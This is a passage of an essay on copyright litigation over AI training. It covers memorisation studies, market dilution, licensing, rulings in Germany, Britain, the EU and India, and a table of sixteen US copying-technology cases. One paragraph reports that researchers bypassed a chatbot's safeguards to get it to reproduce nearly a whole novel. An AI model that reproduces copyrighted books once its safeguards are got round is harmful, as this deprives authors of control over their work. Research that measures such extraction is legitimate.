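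### How much of a book a model can reproduce

OpenAI's expert searched ChatGPT's answers in a sample drawn from 20 million conversations and found 14 passages from the 212 books. All but two were 32 words or shorter, about the length of a Google snippet, and the longest was 122 words. The authors reviewed a larger sample of 108 million conversations and found 31 passages. Their expert also tried to make OpenAI's models reproduce the books, mostly by giving them passages to continue. More than 5.3 million prompts produced one unbroken run of 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*, 0.62 percent of the novel.

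These figures are good evidence that people rarely use ChatGPT to read these books. At OpenAI's rate, a billion conversations would contain about 700 passages from the 212 books, nearly all of them too short to replace the books themselves. The figures are weaker evidence about what the models have memorised, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filters their answers as they appear.

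In 2025 Feder Cooper, Mark Lemley and colleagues found much more when they tested downloadable models without such filters. They gave each model about 40 words from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 40 or so. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was above one half for 42 percent of the first *Harry Potter* novel, but for only 0.13 percent of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. Chhabria therefore had good reason to find that Llama could not reproduce the plaintiffs' books, but J.K. Rowling would have had a much stronger case.

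In January 2026 a team of four computer scientists, led by Ahmed Ahmed and including Cooper, reported a test of commercial chatbots. They supplied the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. After they bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, it produced almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced about 4 percent before it refused to continue, which is consistent with OpenAI's own evidence that its safeguards work fairly well.

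Someone who wants to read *Harry Potter* will not get it from a model, since it is much easier to find a pirated copy, so the studies do not establish that readers use models as substitutes for books. But they make it harder to argue that training extracts only general patterns of language, at least for the most famous books. A copyright owner could also argue that a model which has memorised a book is itself a copy of it, and that anyone who distributes the model distributes the book. This would be especially a problem for companies like Meta that let the public download their models, because no filter on their own servers can protect them.

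### Whether dilution counts, and whether anyone can prove it

The U.S. Copyright Office endorsed market dilution before Chhabria did. In a pre-publication report released in May 2025, it called the theory "uncharted territory" but concluded that courts should consider it, because models can quickly produce large amounts of work similar in kind to their training data. The Office expected non-commercial research to qualify more easily as fair use. It said that a company went beyond established limits when it used vast numbers of works commercially to make content that competed with them, especially if it had obtained them illegally. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office the day after the report's release. The report does not bind judges, and in its brief in the OpenAI case, the government now takes a more favorable view of training.

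OpenAI argues that competition from works that copy nothing is not a harm that copyright law recognises. It can cite *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 case in which Accolade copied Sega's software to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit held this was fair use, although the new games competed with Sega's. In the case about 2 Live Crew's parody, the Supreme Court also declined to count every lost sale as a harm. Chhabria's answer is essentially about scale, because a model can help produce novels without the limits Accolade's programmers faced in writing games.

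Sag raises a different objection, that copyright gives rights to individual owners and fits poorly with harm to authors as a group. If OpenAI had left Grisham's novels out of its training data, its models would write legal thrillers almost as well, so copying his books would account for hardly any of the dilution he suffers. The owners can reply that *Sony* requires a court to ask what would happen if the practice became widespread. If every developer copied every thriller, the effect on thriller writers could be large even though no single book made much difference. This reply seems sound, but the owners would also have to show that models trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would write noticeably worse thrillers.

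A 2025 experiment gives the theory some support. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked trained writers and AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Expert readers, who did not know which passages were AI-generated, strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions and examples. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred its passages for both style and quality. The extra training and writing cost about $81 per author.

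The result connects copying particular books with an ability to compete with their author, a link that Sag argues is missing. But the extra training used one author's books at a time, unlike OpenAI's ordinary training. The experiment also did not measure sales, and liking 450 words may not lead people to buy a whole novel.

The sales evidence favours the defendants so far. OpenAI says that its plaintiffs could not identify any book written with its models or any sale they had lost, and that several of them have published very successful books since ChatGPT appeared. However, famous novelists are a poor test, because the authors most likely to suffer dilution are less well known. Chhabria thought AI-written books would do little damage to an established writer such as Agatha Christie, but might prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. It is difficult to prove that an unknown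 writer would otherwise have sold more books.

The film studios lost to Sony partly because they sued before they could show harm. Authors who sue now may therefore lose on dilution even if the theory is right, and later plaintiffs might win with better data. Stein could also hold that dilution is not a recognised harm, which would end such claims in his court unless the Second Circuit disagreed.

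### The market for training licences

Owners can also try to show harm by arguing that they lost the licence fees a developer should have paid. This argument defeated Texaco. Bibas accepted it in *Ross*, writing that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough". Sag (2025) criticised that passage in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the argument for books. The Copyright Office took a position close to *Texaco*, that lost fees should count where licences are available or likely to be.

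Developers and publishers have signed licences. In 2024 News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, agreed to let OpenAI use its journalism for a reported $250 million over five years. HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which a technology company, reportedly Microsoft, would pay $5,000 to train on each non-fiction book, with the money split equally between author and publisher. The Copyright Alliance told Stein that the market for training licences was already robust.

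Sag replies that these agreements are weaker evidence than they seem. A developer may pay for access to material it could not otherwise reach, or to avoid a lawsuit, even if it doesn't need permission to train. News Corp's agreement also let OpenAI display News Corp articles in answers to users, which is a different use from training. Sag also thinks licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Ten trillion words would fill 100 million books of 100,000 words each, and much of the text comes from websites whose authors nobody could trace.

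This last point is strong for anonymous web pages but much weaker for publishers. The Copyright Clearance Center did not license every journal, and Texaco lost because it could have bought a licence for the one it copied. A judge could apply *Texaco* only to owners who sell training licences now, or who could easily start, and find that copying everyone else's work is fair use. Large publishers, newspapers and record companies would then be paid, while most people who posted their writing online would receive nothing.

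The circularity objection is also more serious here than it was in *Texaco*. Congressional committees had encouraged photocopying licences in the 1970s, whereas many training licences date from after the first AI lawsuits. Fear of liability therefore probably created part of the market that owners now cite as evidence of harm. But Meta was considering large payments for books before any court had ruled, which suggests that it saw value in a licence apart from avoiding liability.

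Chhabria dismissed as "ridiculous" the idea that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology. He thought that if the companies needed the books as much as they claimed, they would find a way to pay for them. Radio stations found a way to pay for music, but many digital music start-ups could not, so his prediction depends on whether copyright owners will sell at a price developers can pay.

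## AI training in courts outside the United States

American developers sell their models in most countries, so copyright owners can sue them abroad as well as at home. Few countries have an open-ended defence like fair use. Most instead list the kinds of copying that need no permission, and a company has to show that one of these exceptions covers what it did. Judges there have less room to excuse a new technology because it is useful.

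### Exceptions for data mining

The European Union has had an exception for *text and data mining* since 2019. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) quotes the directive that created it, which defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Companies as well as universities may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them, but an owner can opt out by reserving the right. For works on the internet, the reservation should be in a form that software can read, such as an instruction to web crawlers. A developer therefore needs a licence to mine a newspaper's articles if its website carries such an instruction, but can copy a blog for free if the blogger hasn't added one. Applying *Texaco* to AI training in the United States could produce much the same split.

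Japanese law gives developers more freedom. Since 2019 it has let anyone copy a work for a purpose other than enjoying what the work expresses, and the statute gives data analysis as an example. Owners cannot opt out, but the exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm their interests. Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, even commercially, and contracts cannot override this exception. Singapore also has a general fair use defence. Neither country's data analysis exception would cover a chatbot's output of long passages from a copyrighted novel.

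Britain's exception for data analysis covers only non-commercial research. India's closest defence, fair dealing, covers a short list of purposes, including private research, criticism and reporting current events.

### Songs stored in a model

GEMA, which collects fees for songwriters, composers and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors. The Munich Regional Court ruled in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025, according to Stokholm's *AI training meets copyright law*. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and held that memorised lyrics are copies, even though they exist only as numbers spread through the models' parameters. The data mining exception did not protect OpenAI because the models had kept the lyrics themselves, not just information about them. OpenAI has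 appealed to Munich's higher regional court, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*.

People cannot read a song in a model's parameters, just as they could not read one in the piano rolls of *White-Smith*. But the Munich judges, much like Justice Holmes in that case, cared about whether the song could be recovered.

GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, an American company whose program turns a short written request into a song. The case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, Suno did not dispute that it had trained a version of its model on them. The law firm CMS reports that Suno blamed GEMA's prompts for the offending output, but the court held Suno responsible. According to The Freelance's *German court finds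 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which still contains the song although some of the sound has been discarded. They also found that Suno had taken the music from YouTube by bypassing its download restrictions.

The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six songs for training in the United States, stop storing them in the model and stop offering that model in Germany. The penalty for each breach is 250,000 euros, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. Suno must also disclose its revenues so that the court can set damages. Deleting a song from a model's parameters is much harder than deleting a file, so Suno would probably have to retrain the model or withdraw it.

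Suno had argued that American law governed the training and that the training was fair use. The German judges agreed that American law applied but rejected the fair use defence. According to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*, they distinguished the rulings for Anthropic and Meta because those models had not reproduced the plaintiffs' books for users, whereas simple prompts made Suno's model produce songs substantially similar to GEMA's. This reading is plausible, since Judge Alsup had himself said that infringing output would have made Anthropic's a different case. American courts do not have to follow the German judgment, which was not final when Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) described it. Suno said it was considering an appeal.

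### A model that stores no pictures

A week before GEMA's first victory, the High Court in London ruled the other way on whether a model is a copy. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, for using millions of its pictures without permission. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim over the training because it had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in Britain. It also dropped its claim over the model's output because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images.

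Getty's main remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an infringing copy, which British law forbids a business to import or distribute. Getty argued that this was true even if the model contained no photographs, because making it had involved copying them. Justice Joanna Smith agreed that the law could apply to something intangible, such as a downloadable model. But she held that a model that stores none of the photographs is not an infringing copy. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over images that carried versions of its watermark.

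In November 2026, Getty asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable for infringing Getty's copyright, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Freelance, a newsletter for British journalists, describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting this one. The two courts did describe models differently, but they had different evidence. GEMA could show that the models reproduced its songs, while Getty's argument did not depend on the model containing any pictures. A British judge who saw a model reproduce a whole lyric on request might well find that the model contained a copy. Since models memorise famous works best, the same model could be a copy of one owner's work but not of another's.

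### Google's answers about the news

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has its first generative AI case. Like Company, which runs news websites in Hungary, sued Google over Gemini, a chatbot that looks up web pages and uses them to write its answers. European press publishers have a right over online uses of their articles that is separate from the authors' copyright. Like Company said Google had infringed this right by training Gemini on its articles and by reproducing them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court paused the case to ask the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law.

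Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union before it rules, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and training is not an "online use" of a publication. But he added that the data mining exception generally permits training, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He called some of his views on training provisional.

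Szpunar was tougher on Gemini's answers. In his view, whether Gemini infringes depends on how it got the article, such as by evading a paywall, and on what its answer contains. Publishers have no monopoly on facts, so if an article reports that a minister has resigned, Gemini's answer can include that fact. But Gemini may infringe if it reuses the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. Google would be responsible if such copying were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against it.

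The judges have not yet ruled and do not have to follow the adviser. If they agree with him, Google might have to pay for news, as Kitson (2026) points out in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*. Google could instead make Gemini report only the facts in its own words, which would cost much less but leave publishers with the same loss of readers. Google would then be free to train but more restricted in what it repeats, a position much like the one the Wikimedia Foundation suggested to the American judge in the OpenAI cases.

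Thibault Schrepel, a competition law scholar, criticizes the opinion on different grounds. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), he counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with Google, which no competition authority has found. This is a serious problem because a right to refuse is worth little to a website that depends on Google for its readers. Even ASCAP had to cut its price once radio stations could do without its music.

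The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could have the opposite result, pushing Europe towards an economy of licences in which foreign multinationals sell AI as a service, without settling whether creators consent or who gets the money. Large companies can afford licences more easily than start-ups, as the digital music companies of the early 2000s found.

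### The Delhi ruling

Asian News International (ANI), a news agency, was the first Indian media company to sue OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to restrain OpenAI while the case continues. He held that storing ANI's articles to train ChatGPT did not infringe copyright and that training was fair dealing (Kishor 2026, *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT*).

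Bansal relied more openly on the technology's popularity than any of the American judges had. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, he thought an injunction would hurt millions of ChatGPT users and the development of language models in India. This was a reason to withhold an order before trial, when a judge has to compare the harm of acting with the harm of waiting, but it would not by itself save OpenAI from paying damages.

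He also held that developing language models would become uneconomic if developers needed licences from many sources. The Court of Claims had a similar worry about library photocopying in 1973. The objection is a good one against licences that a developer must negotiate one by one, but weaker against a single licence covering everybody. An Indian government department had proposed a compulsory licence of that kind for AI training, with royalties for owners, but Bansal disagreed with its paper.

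ANI appealed, arguing that Indian law allows fair dealing but not fair use, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). That argument looks strong, since training a commercial chatbot does not fit easily into the purposes listed for fair dealing. In September 2026 the appeal judges asked OpenAI to reply and declined to restrain it before hearing its side.

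### Whether a foreign court can reach an American developer

Copyright law is national, so if a company copies a German song on a computer in Oregon, American law normally decides whether it infringed. The training claim in London therefore failed for lack of evidence about where the training took place, and the Munich court had to apply American law to Suno. The Suno judgment was the first in Europe to hold that training done entirely outside the EU could make a company liable in Germany, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026).

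That part of the judgment would be hard to enforce. American courts often enforce foreign awards of damages, but they generally do not collect foreign fines and rarely enforce foreign orders to stop doing something. GEMA could much more easily enforce the ban on offering the model in Germany, or collect damages from any assets Suno had in the EU. A small company with no European assets or customers could probably ignore the court, but Google and OpenAI do too much business in Europe to do that.

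So the place where a company offers its model matters more than the place where it trained it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than a court could by requiring any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs from data mining. According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the training took place. A developer that wants to sell one model everywhere therefore has a reason to follow the strictest training rules among the markets it is unwilling to lose.

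Stability and OpenAI already filter their models' outputs, which is the cheapest way to comply with a ruling. If the British view of models prevails, filters may be enough. Under the Munich view, the memorised song is itself an infringing copy, so the model still infringes even if a filter hides the song. The developer must then license the song, retrain the model without it or offer the model in another market.

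Some AI companies have chosen to pay for licences. Suno settled an American lawsuit with Warner Music in November 2025 and agreed to replace its models with licensed ones. OpenAI has signed agreements with European news publishers, including Axel Springer in Germany and *Le Monde* in France. GEMA also wants to sell licences, but in 2024 it proposed a fee of 30 percent of a provider's net income from generative AI music. American broadcasters set up a rival to ASCAP when it demanded 7.5 percent.

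Companies have also withdrawn products over legal demands, though the best-known cases were not copyright disputes over AI training. Google closed its news service in Spain in 2014 after Spain required it to pay publishers, and reopened it in 2022 once the law let publishers negotiate individually. When Canada passed a law to make platforms pay for news, Meta blocked news there in 2023, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator, and restored it about four weeks later after making changes.

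Each company kept running and improving its product in other countries. Similarly, a copyright ruling in a single country would probably make a developer lose some customers or pay a licence fee, but wouldn't stop its training in America. A ruling that covered the whole EU would be harder to avoid by leaving the market, so the pending judgment in *Like Company* matters more to developers than anything a court in Munich or Delhi can order alone.

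## What the copying cases have in common, and where they differ

Between 1908 and 2026, American courts ruled in at least sixteen disputes over copying technologies other than AI. The table below groups suits over the same technology in one row unless the courts disagreed or the services worked differently. It omits digital audio tape because no court ruled on it.

| Technology and year of ruling | Users around the ruling | Holding | The company sued | The technology | Were owners paid for the copying? |
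|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano rolls, 1908 | 70,000 to 75,000 instruments in 1902 | No infringement | Kept selling rolls | Continued | Yes, by statute from 1909 |
| Radio, 1923 to 1931 | Few in 1923, a mass medium by 1931 | Infringed | Stations stayed on the air | Continued | Yes, through ASCAP and BMI |
| Cable television, 1968 and 1974 | About 13,000 homes on the first defendant's systems in 1960 | No infringement | Kept operating | Continued | Yes, under the 1976 Act |
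| Library photocopying, 1973 | About 200,000 requests a year at two libraries | Fair use | Kept copying | Continued | No |
| Video recorder, 1984 | 4 to 5 million homes | Fair use; maker not liable | Kept selling | Continued | No |
| Business photocopying, 1991 to 1996 | 400 to 500 scientists at Texaco | Infringed | Texaco settled; many copy shops began paying | Continued | Yes, through licences |
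| MP3.com, 2000 | 40 million, by its own count in 2001 | Infringed | Settled, then sold | Continued in licensed form | Yes, in settlements |
| Napster, 2001 | 26 million at home | Probably liable | Closed | Users moved to other programs | Its investors settled |
| Image search, 2003 and 2007 | No count | Fair use | Google kept its service | Continued | No |
| Grokster, 2005 | Over 100 million downloads, with StreamCast | Liable for inducement | Closed | Users moved to other programs | No royalty |
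| Remote recorder, 2008 | None yet | No infringement | Free to launch | Spread to other companies | Nothing extra |
| Aereo, 2014 | No count; opened in 2012 | Infringed | Bankrupt | Licensed streaming replaced it | No royalty |
| Book search, 2014 and 2015 | No count, but in general use | Fair use | Kept its service | Continued | No |
| Television clip search, 2018 | No count | Clips infringed | Lost the use of Fox's clips | Search is lawful; clips need a licence | For licensed clips |
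| Lending of scanned books, 2024 | No count | Infringed | Stopped lending the publishers' books | Licensed e-book lending continues | Through licensed e-books |
| Internet access, 2026 | No count | Not liable | Billion-dollar verdict reversed | Continued | No |

Popularity did not protect companies in court. MP3.com, Napster and Grokster had the largest user figures, and all three lost, while Cablevision won before its remote recorder had any customers. The comparison is rough because some figures count machines and others count people or requests.

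### Counting the outcomes

Courts ruled for the defendant in eight of the sixteen disputes, but that count is a poor measure of accommodation. Radio stations stayed on the air after losing, and piano-roll makers soon had to pay even though they had won.

On a strict definition, a court or Congress accommodates a technology only if the company can go on offering it without permission or payment. Six of the sixteen (38 percent) qualify: library photocopying, the video recorder, image search, the remote recorder, book search and internet access. Including piano rolls, radio, cable television and business photocopying, which continued for a fee, raises the total to ten (63 percent). The loosest definition requires only that the public can still do what the technology let them do, whoever provides it. All sixteen then qualify, because licensed services now offer what Napster and Aereo offered,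 and libraries still lend e-books.

The claim that copying technologies always survive is true only in its loosest form, and in that form it is weak evidence about courts. People wanted music over the internet, and somebody would probably have sold it to them however the judges ruled.

Entrenched technologies have a much better record than the sixteen as a whole. Nine of the sixteen were widely used, had lawful users and had attracted investment when a court ruled: piano rolls, radio, cable, both kinds of photocopying, the video recorder, image search, book search and internet access. Courts ruled for seven of them, and the other two, radio and business photocopying, continued under licences after losing. All nine survived, which is the best available evidence that lawsuits do not remove entrenched technologies.

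The pattern is weaker than it looks, partly because the definition requires lawful users and courts decide which users are lawful. Betamax owners counted as lawful users because five justices ruled that they were. If the Ninth Circuit had agreed that Napster's users were making fair use of the music, Napster would have had millions of lawful users and would count as another survivor. Nine survivals is also a small sample. Even if one in four entrenched technologies failed, nine in a row would survive about 8 percent of the time.

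The rulings also influenced one another. Justice Stevens, for example, cited the piano-roll, cable and photocopying cases in support of Sony. If the owners had won one more vote in each of the library photocopying and video recorder cases, the strict count would have fallen from six to four.

### The conditions that went with each result

Having lawful users helped a company when copyright owners sued it over its customers' copying. Sony and Cox won because video recorders and internet access have plenty of lawful uses. Napster and Grokster, whose networks carried mostly copyrighted files, lost. The justices in *Grokster*, however, relied on the company's intent and split evenly on whether its lawful uses were enough. Lawful users helped much less when the company copied or performed the works itself. Bamberger and MP3.com both lost, even though Bamberger's radio listeners had done nothing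 wrong and MP3.com's customers were supposed to own the CDs already.

Nine of the sixteen disputes were decided mainly on fair use. In seven of those nine, the defendant lost if its copies let people use the work without going to its owner, and won if they did not. Defendants lost over Texaco's photocopies, MP3.com's albums, Napster's songs, TVEyes's clips and the Internet Archive's books, and won over thumbnails and snippets. The exceptions are library photocopying and the video recorder, where the defendants won even though the copies gave people whole articles and whole programmes.

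Whether a working licence market existed predicts the results about as well. Texaco could have bought a licence for its photocopies, and publishers were already licensing e-books to libraries when the Internet Archive lent its scans. The main exception is Perfect 10, which sold small pictures for phones and still lost to Google. Napster is an unclear case, because the record companies were only beginning to sell downloads.

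Together, the two conditions fit all nine disputes. The defendants lost only when their copies replaced the original *and* the copyright owners were already selling something similar or preparing to. The libraries and the Betamax owners had no practical way to buy permission, and Google's thumbnails had not been shown to replace anything. The rule also fits HathiTrust, the universities' digital library, which was allowed to give people with print disabilities the full text of books even though Samuelson classes that use as not transformative. But it is easy to find a rule that fits nine known results, so how well this one predicts new cases matters more.

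Evidence of bad intent badly hurt Grokster's case and somewhat hurt Napster's, but such evidence did not always decide the outcome. James Smith's copy shop lost without it. YouTube's staff had shown contempt for copyright, according to Samuelson, but the site defeated the media company Viacom because it removed infringing videos when owners reported them, as the 1998 Act required. In *The Copyright Paradox*, Wu distinguishes between judges who look for a bad actor and judges who weigh a technology's effects on public welfare. *Cox* moved contributory liability towards the first approach by requiring intent.

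Control over copying helped some defendants and hurt others. Sony benefited from having no control over a recorder after selling it, while Napster's control of its index counted against it. Grokster's designers then avoided having an index, but Grokster still lost. Google controlled all of its book scans and won largely because it used that control to limit what readers saw.

Congress's readiness to act had more influence on whether copyright owners were paid than on how the courts ruled. It was already revising the copyright law when the courts ruled on piano rolls and cable, and in both disputes it created a compulsory licence that paid the owners. It created no such licence for home video recording. In Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), a conference transcript, Samuelson recalls that when a sponsor of one of the home-taping bills tried to discuss it, other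 members walked out to prevent a quorum. For music taping, the obstacle was the number of people doing it. A congressional research office found that four in ten Americans over the age of ten had taped music at home.

Congress did act when the industries brought it an agreement. The 1992 law on digital tape came from one, but the computer industry had hard drives left out, so people soon copied music by other means. In 1995 the Clinton administration proposed holding online services strictly liable for their users' infringement. By 1998 copyright owners had accepted immunity for the services in exchange for a ban on breaking digital locks.

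Wealthier defendants could survive lawsuits, but they did not always win. Texaco could afford years of litigation and still lost. Napster, Grokster, Aereo and MP3.com, the four defendants that closed or sold themselves, were all young internet companies. Legal costs alone can put a small firm out of business. Crawford recounts that 321 Studios, which sold software for copying DVDs, closed soon after its chief executive said it had legal bills of $850,000 a month and only weeks of money left. At that rate, Sony's seven years in court would have cost more than $70 million.

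### How scholars explain the pattern

*The Exclusive Right to Their Writings* (Ginsburg 2002) restates her proposal that copyright owners do better when they want a share of a new market than when they want to eliminate a harmless technology. Ginsburg describes the reasoning courts used to protect such technologies as often "strained, not to say disingenuous". She says that when the new market competes with the old one instead of supplementing it, courts and Congress let owners control the new market and charge market prices.

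Her theory holds up better on harm than on motive. Owners who asked for money lost the library photocopying and Google Books cases, while the record companies, which wanted Napster stopped, won because the judges saw harm. *Copyright and control over new technologies of dissemination* suggests that Napster lost because courts had come to see unlicensed copying online as keeping owners out of new digital markets.

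Wu (2004), in *Copyright's Communications Policy*, focuses on the companies that distribute works rather than on their authors. A new distributor is cheaper partly because its technology is better and partly because it does not pay for the works. An established distributor needs the government's help to shut it down or make it pay. Neither side can predict what the government will do, so they fight instead of settling. He finds that between 1900 and 1976 courts were reluctant to give established companies rights they could use against a rival with better technology, and that compulsory licences were the usual result. By 1997, cable companies had paid about $2.3 billion under their compulsory licences.

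Radio does not fit Wu's theory easily, because composers won in 1923, 1925 and 1931. He treats it as partly a dispute between authors and a new distributor instead of one between two distributors, which may explain the different outcome. His theory explains the statutes better than it explains the judgments. It has also held up in one respect, since Noti-Victor (2023) observes that exceptions, exemptions and regulated prices still govern many copyright industries, although some scholars expected digital technology to make ordinary licensing so efficient that these arrangements would matter less.

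DiCola and Sag (2012) studied piano rolls, radio, video recorders and internet radio. They concluded that owners and technology companies usually reach a licensing deal, but only after some form of government intervention. This was true of the early disputes, in which piano-roll makers and cable companies won in court but ended up paying anyway. The six other winners, from the photocopying libraries to Cox, were not made to pay afterwards. A company that wins today therefore has less reason to expect a compulsory licence than the history before 1976 suggests.

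Samuelson thinks market harm is the main issue. *Fair Use Defenses in Disruptive Technology Cases* traces it through disputes since the 1970s, and her 2025 talk concludes that courts want more than speculation about harm and do not treat a large number of copies as proof of it. Copyright owners have long resented having to prove harm, and in 1982 David Ladd, then head of the Copyright Office, complained that this requirement had become a weapon against copyright. Market harm explains the nine fair use disputes well but not the other seven, where harm was not part of the legal test.

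*Is a Fair Use Forever Fair?* (Modak-Truran, 2023) cites surveys of opinions from 1978 to 2019 to show that the purpose of the use and its effect on the market best predict who wins fair use cases. But even in these cases, a finding of harm is not independent of the result, because the same judge writes both and may find harm more readily after deciding that the use is unfair.

Modak-Truran has a different explanation, that courts have tended to favour the technology in television cases and the owners in music cases. The sixteen disputes support this only weakly. Television technologies won three of their five disputes, losing with Aereo and TVEyes, and owners won four of the six disputes mainly about music. A plausible reason for the difference is that broadcasters had already given their programmes away, while record companies sold their recordings.

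He also argues that accommodations can go out of date. The *Sony* majority pictured people watching a programme once and erasing it, but NBCUniversal has since marketed a streaming service to people who want to watch *The Office* again. He wants courts to give an old ruling less weight as the facts it relied on change. On that view, a developer that wins on evidence about 2023 models might still lose a case about later ones.

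### Disputes that left no ruling

All sixteen disputes lasted long enough for a judge to decide them, which biases the sample. Some technologies disappear before a ruling because a founder gives up after a threatening letter, or because investors won't fund a music start-up after others have been sued. These failures leave few records, so the sixteen cases probably overstate how often copying technologies survive. Carrier's interviews about digital music support this, although his subjects had reasons to blame the record companies.

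There is also a bias in the opposite direction. *AI and the Sound of Music* (2024) concludes that copyright law has generally accepted innovations in music, citing examples such as synthesizers and home-recording software. These helped people make music without copying anyone's recordings, so they gave copyright owners little to sue over. In 1961, two engineers at the Radio Corporation of America reported that they had built a "composing machine" that analysed eleven songs by Stephen Foster and produced new tunes with similar patterns. Foster had died in 1864, and his songs were long out of copyright.

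Settlements also distort the count. Wu points out that if everyone knew what the government would do, the two sides would settle quickly. The disputes that reach a judgment are therefore those where both sides thought they had a chance, and we would expect a win rate of about half in such cases even if the law usually favoured one side. The eight wins in sixteen are little evidence of how judges would treat an easy case.

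He also counts at most one major new way of distributing works per decade in the twentieth century, so the sample will grow slowly. For a large AI developer, the best comparison may be with defendants that could pay for a long lawsuit. Government libraries, Sony, Cablevision, Google and Cox all won. Texaco lost, but none of these defendants closed. The early failures are a better guide to what an AI start-up faces.

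### How AI training compares

The large AI developers are at least as strong as any earlier defendant in lawful users and money. Hundreds of millions of people use their products lawfully, though that helps less when the company itself did the copying. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle the claims over its pirated books and went on releasing models. MP3.com's settlements, about a tenth of that sum, led to its sale.

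Intent and control are less favourable to AI developers. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all took books from shadow libraries, which a judge looking for a bad actor would notice. Developers also decide what to copy, though control could help them, as it helped Google, if they show their filters work. Public opinion may add to the risk. Tang's *Copyright's Techno-Pessimist Creep* describes copyright owners using hostility to large technology companies in court and in government. Samuelson thinks this hostility could hurt the AI defendants, and she says the owners have a point about fairness, because developers expect huge profits and have generally paid authors nothing.

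Congress is unlikely to help either side soon. In November 2025 Samuelson reported hearings on AI and copyright but no bills for or against the developers, and she doubted that Congress would pass a compulsory licence even if somebody designed a sound one. Finding the people to pay under such a licence would also be hard. Tushnet (2026), in notes on a conference panel, describes how the old compulsory licence for songs worked poorly in the streaming era, when services filed notices marked "address unknown". In 2018 Congress had to create a central administrator and a database to match songs with their writers. People who write web pages would be much harder to trace than songwriters.

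The two conditions that fit the fair use cases, whether a licence market exists and whether the copies replace the originals, matter most. A licence market now exists for newspapers, large publishers and music companies, though not for most of the web. Whether AI copies replace the originals depends on which copies a court considers. Nobody reads a training set, so training on novels resembles Google's book index, as Samuelson sees it. Lyrics that a chatbot reproduces word for word are more like MP3.com's albums. Under the rule that fits the older cases, developers should win on training and lose on output that copies a work its owner sells or licenses.

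*Ross* is the first good test of that rule and shows a weakness in it. The copied headnotes did not replace anything that Ross's customers read, but Ross lost because its finished product competed with Westlaw. If other courts also ask whether the product competes, instead of whether the copies do, newspapers have a strong case against chatbots that report the news. Novelists would too if they could prove dilution.

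In music, dilution could take money from copyright owners even when AI output copies nothing. Bobby Rosenbloum, who negotiates music licences for online services, explained in the panel discussion *What's Past Is Prologue* (Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues, 2025) that most streaming services divide a pool of money according to plays. Howie Singer, a consultant to the record industry, warned that AI-generated songs could take more of that pool. If they get a tenth of plays, they can take a tenth of the money without copying anyone's melody. Another panellist, Gary Greenstein, noted that a record company could insist on leaving AI songs out of the calculation, but the contract would then have to define an AI song.

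The same panel disagreed about how useful the file-sharing precedents are. Annemarie Bridy, a copyright lawyer at Google, argued that file sharing only distributed existing songs, whereas generative AI makes new things and has thousands of uses outside entertainment. Rosenbloum stressed that earlier machines threatened the way works reached the public, while AI threatens the works themselves.

Rosenbloum's point is the best reason to doubt that the historical pattern applies. Wu distinguishes copyright's rules for rival distributors from its rules for rival authors. Nearly all the accommodations in the sixteen disputes concerned distributors, or machines that helped people copy and find works. A language model that writes thrillers competes with the people who write them, and none of the sixteen disputes involved anything like that. Copyright has traditionally let authors compete with one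 another, so the lack of a precedent does not necessarily favour copyright owners.

### Forecasts of the AI cases

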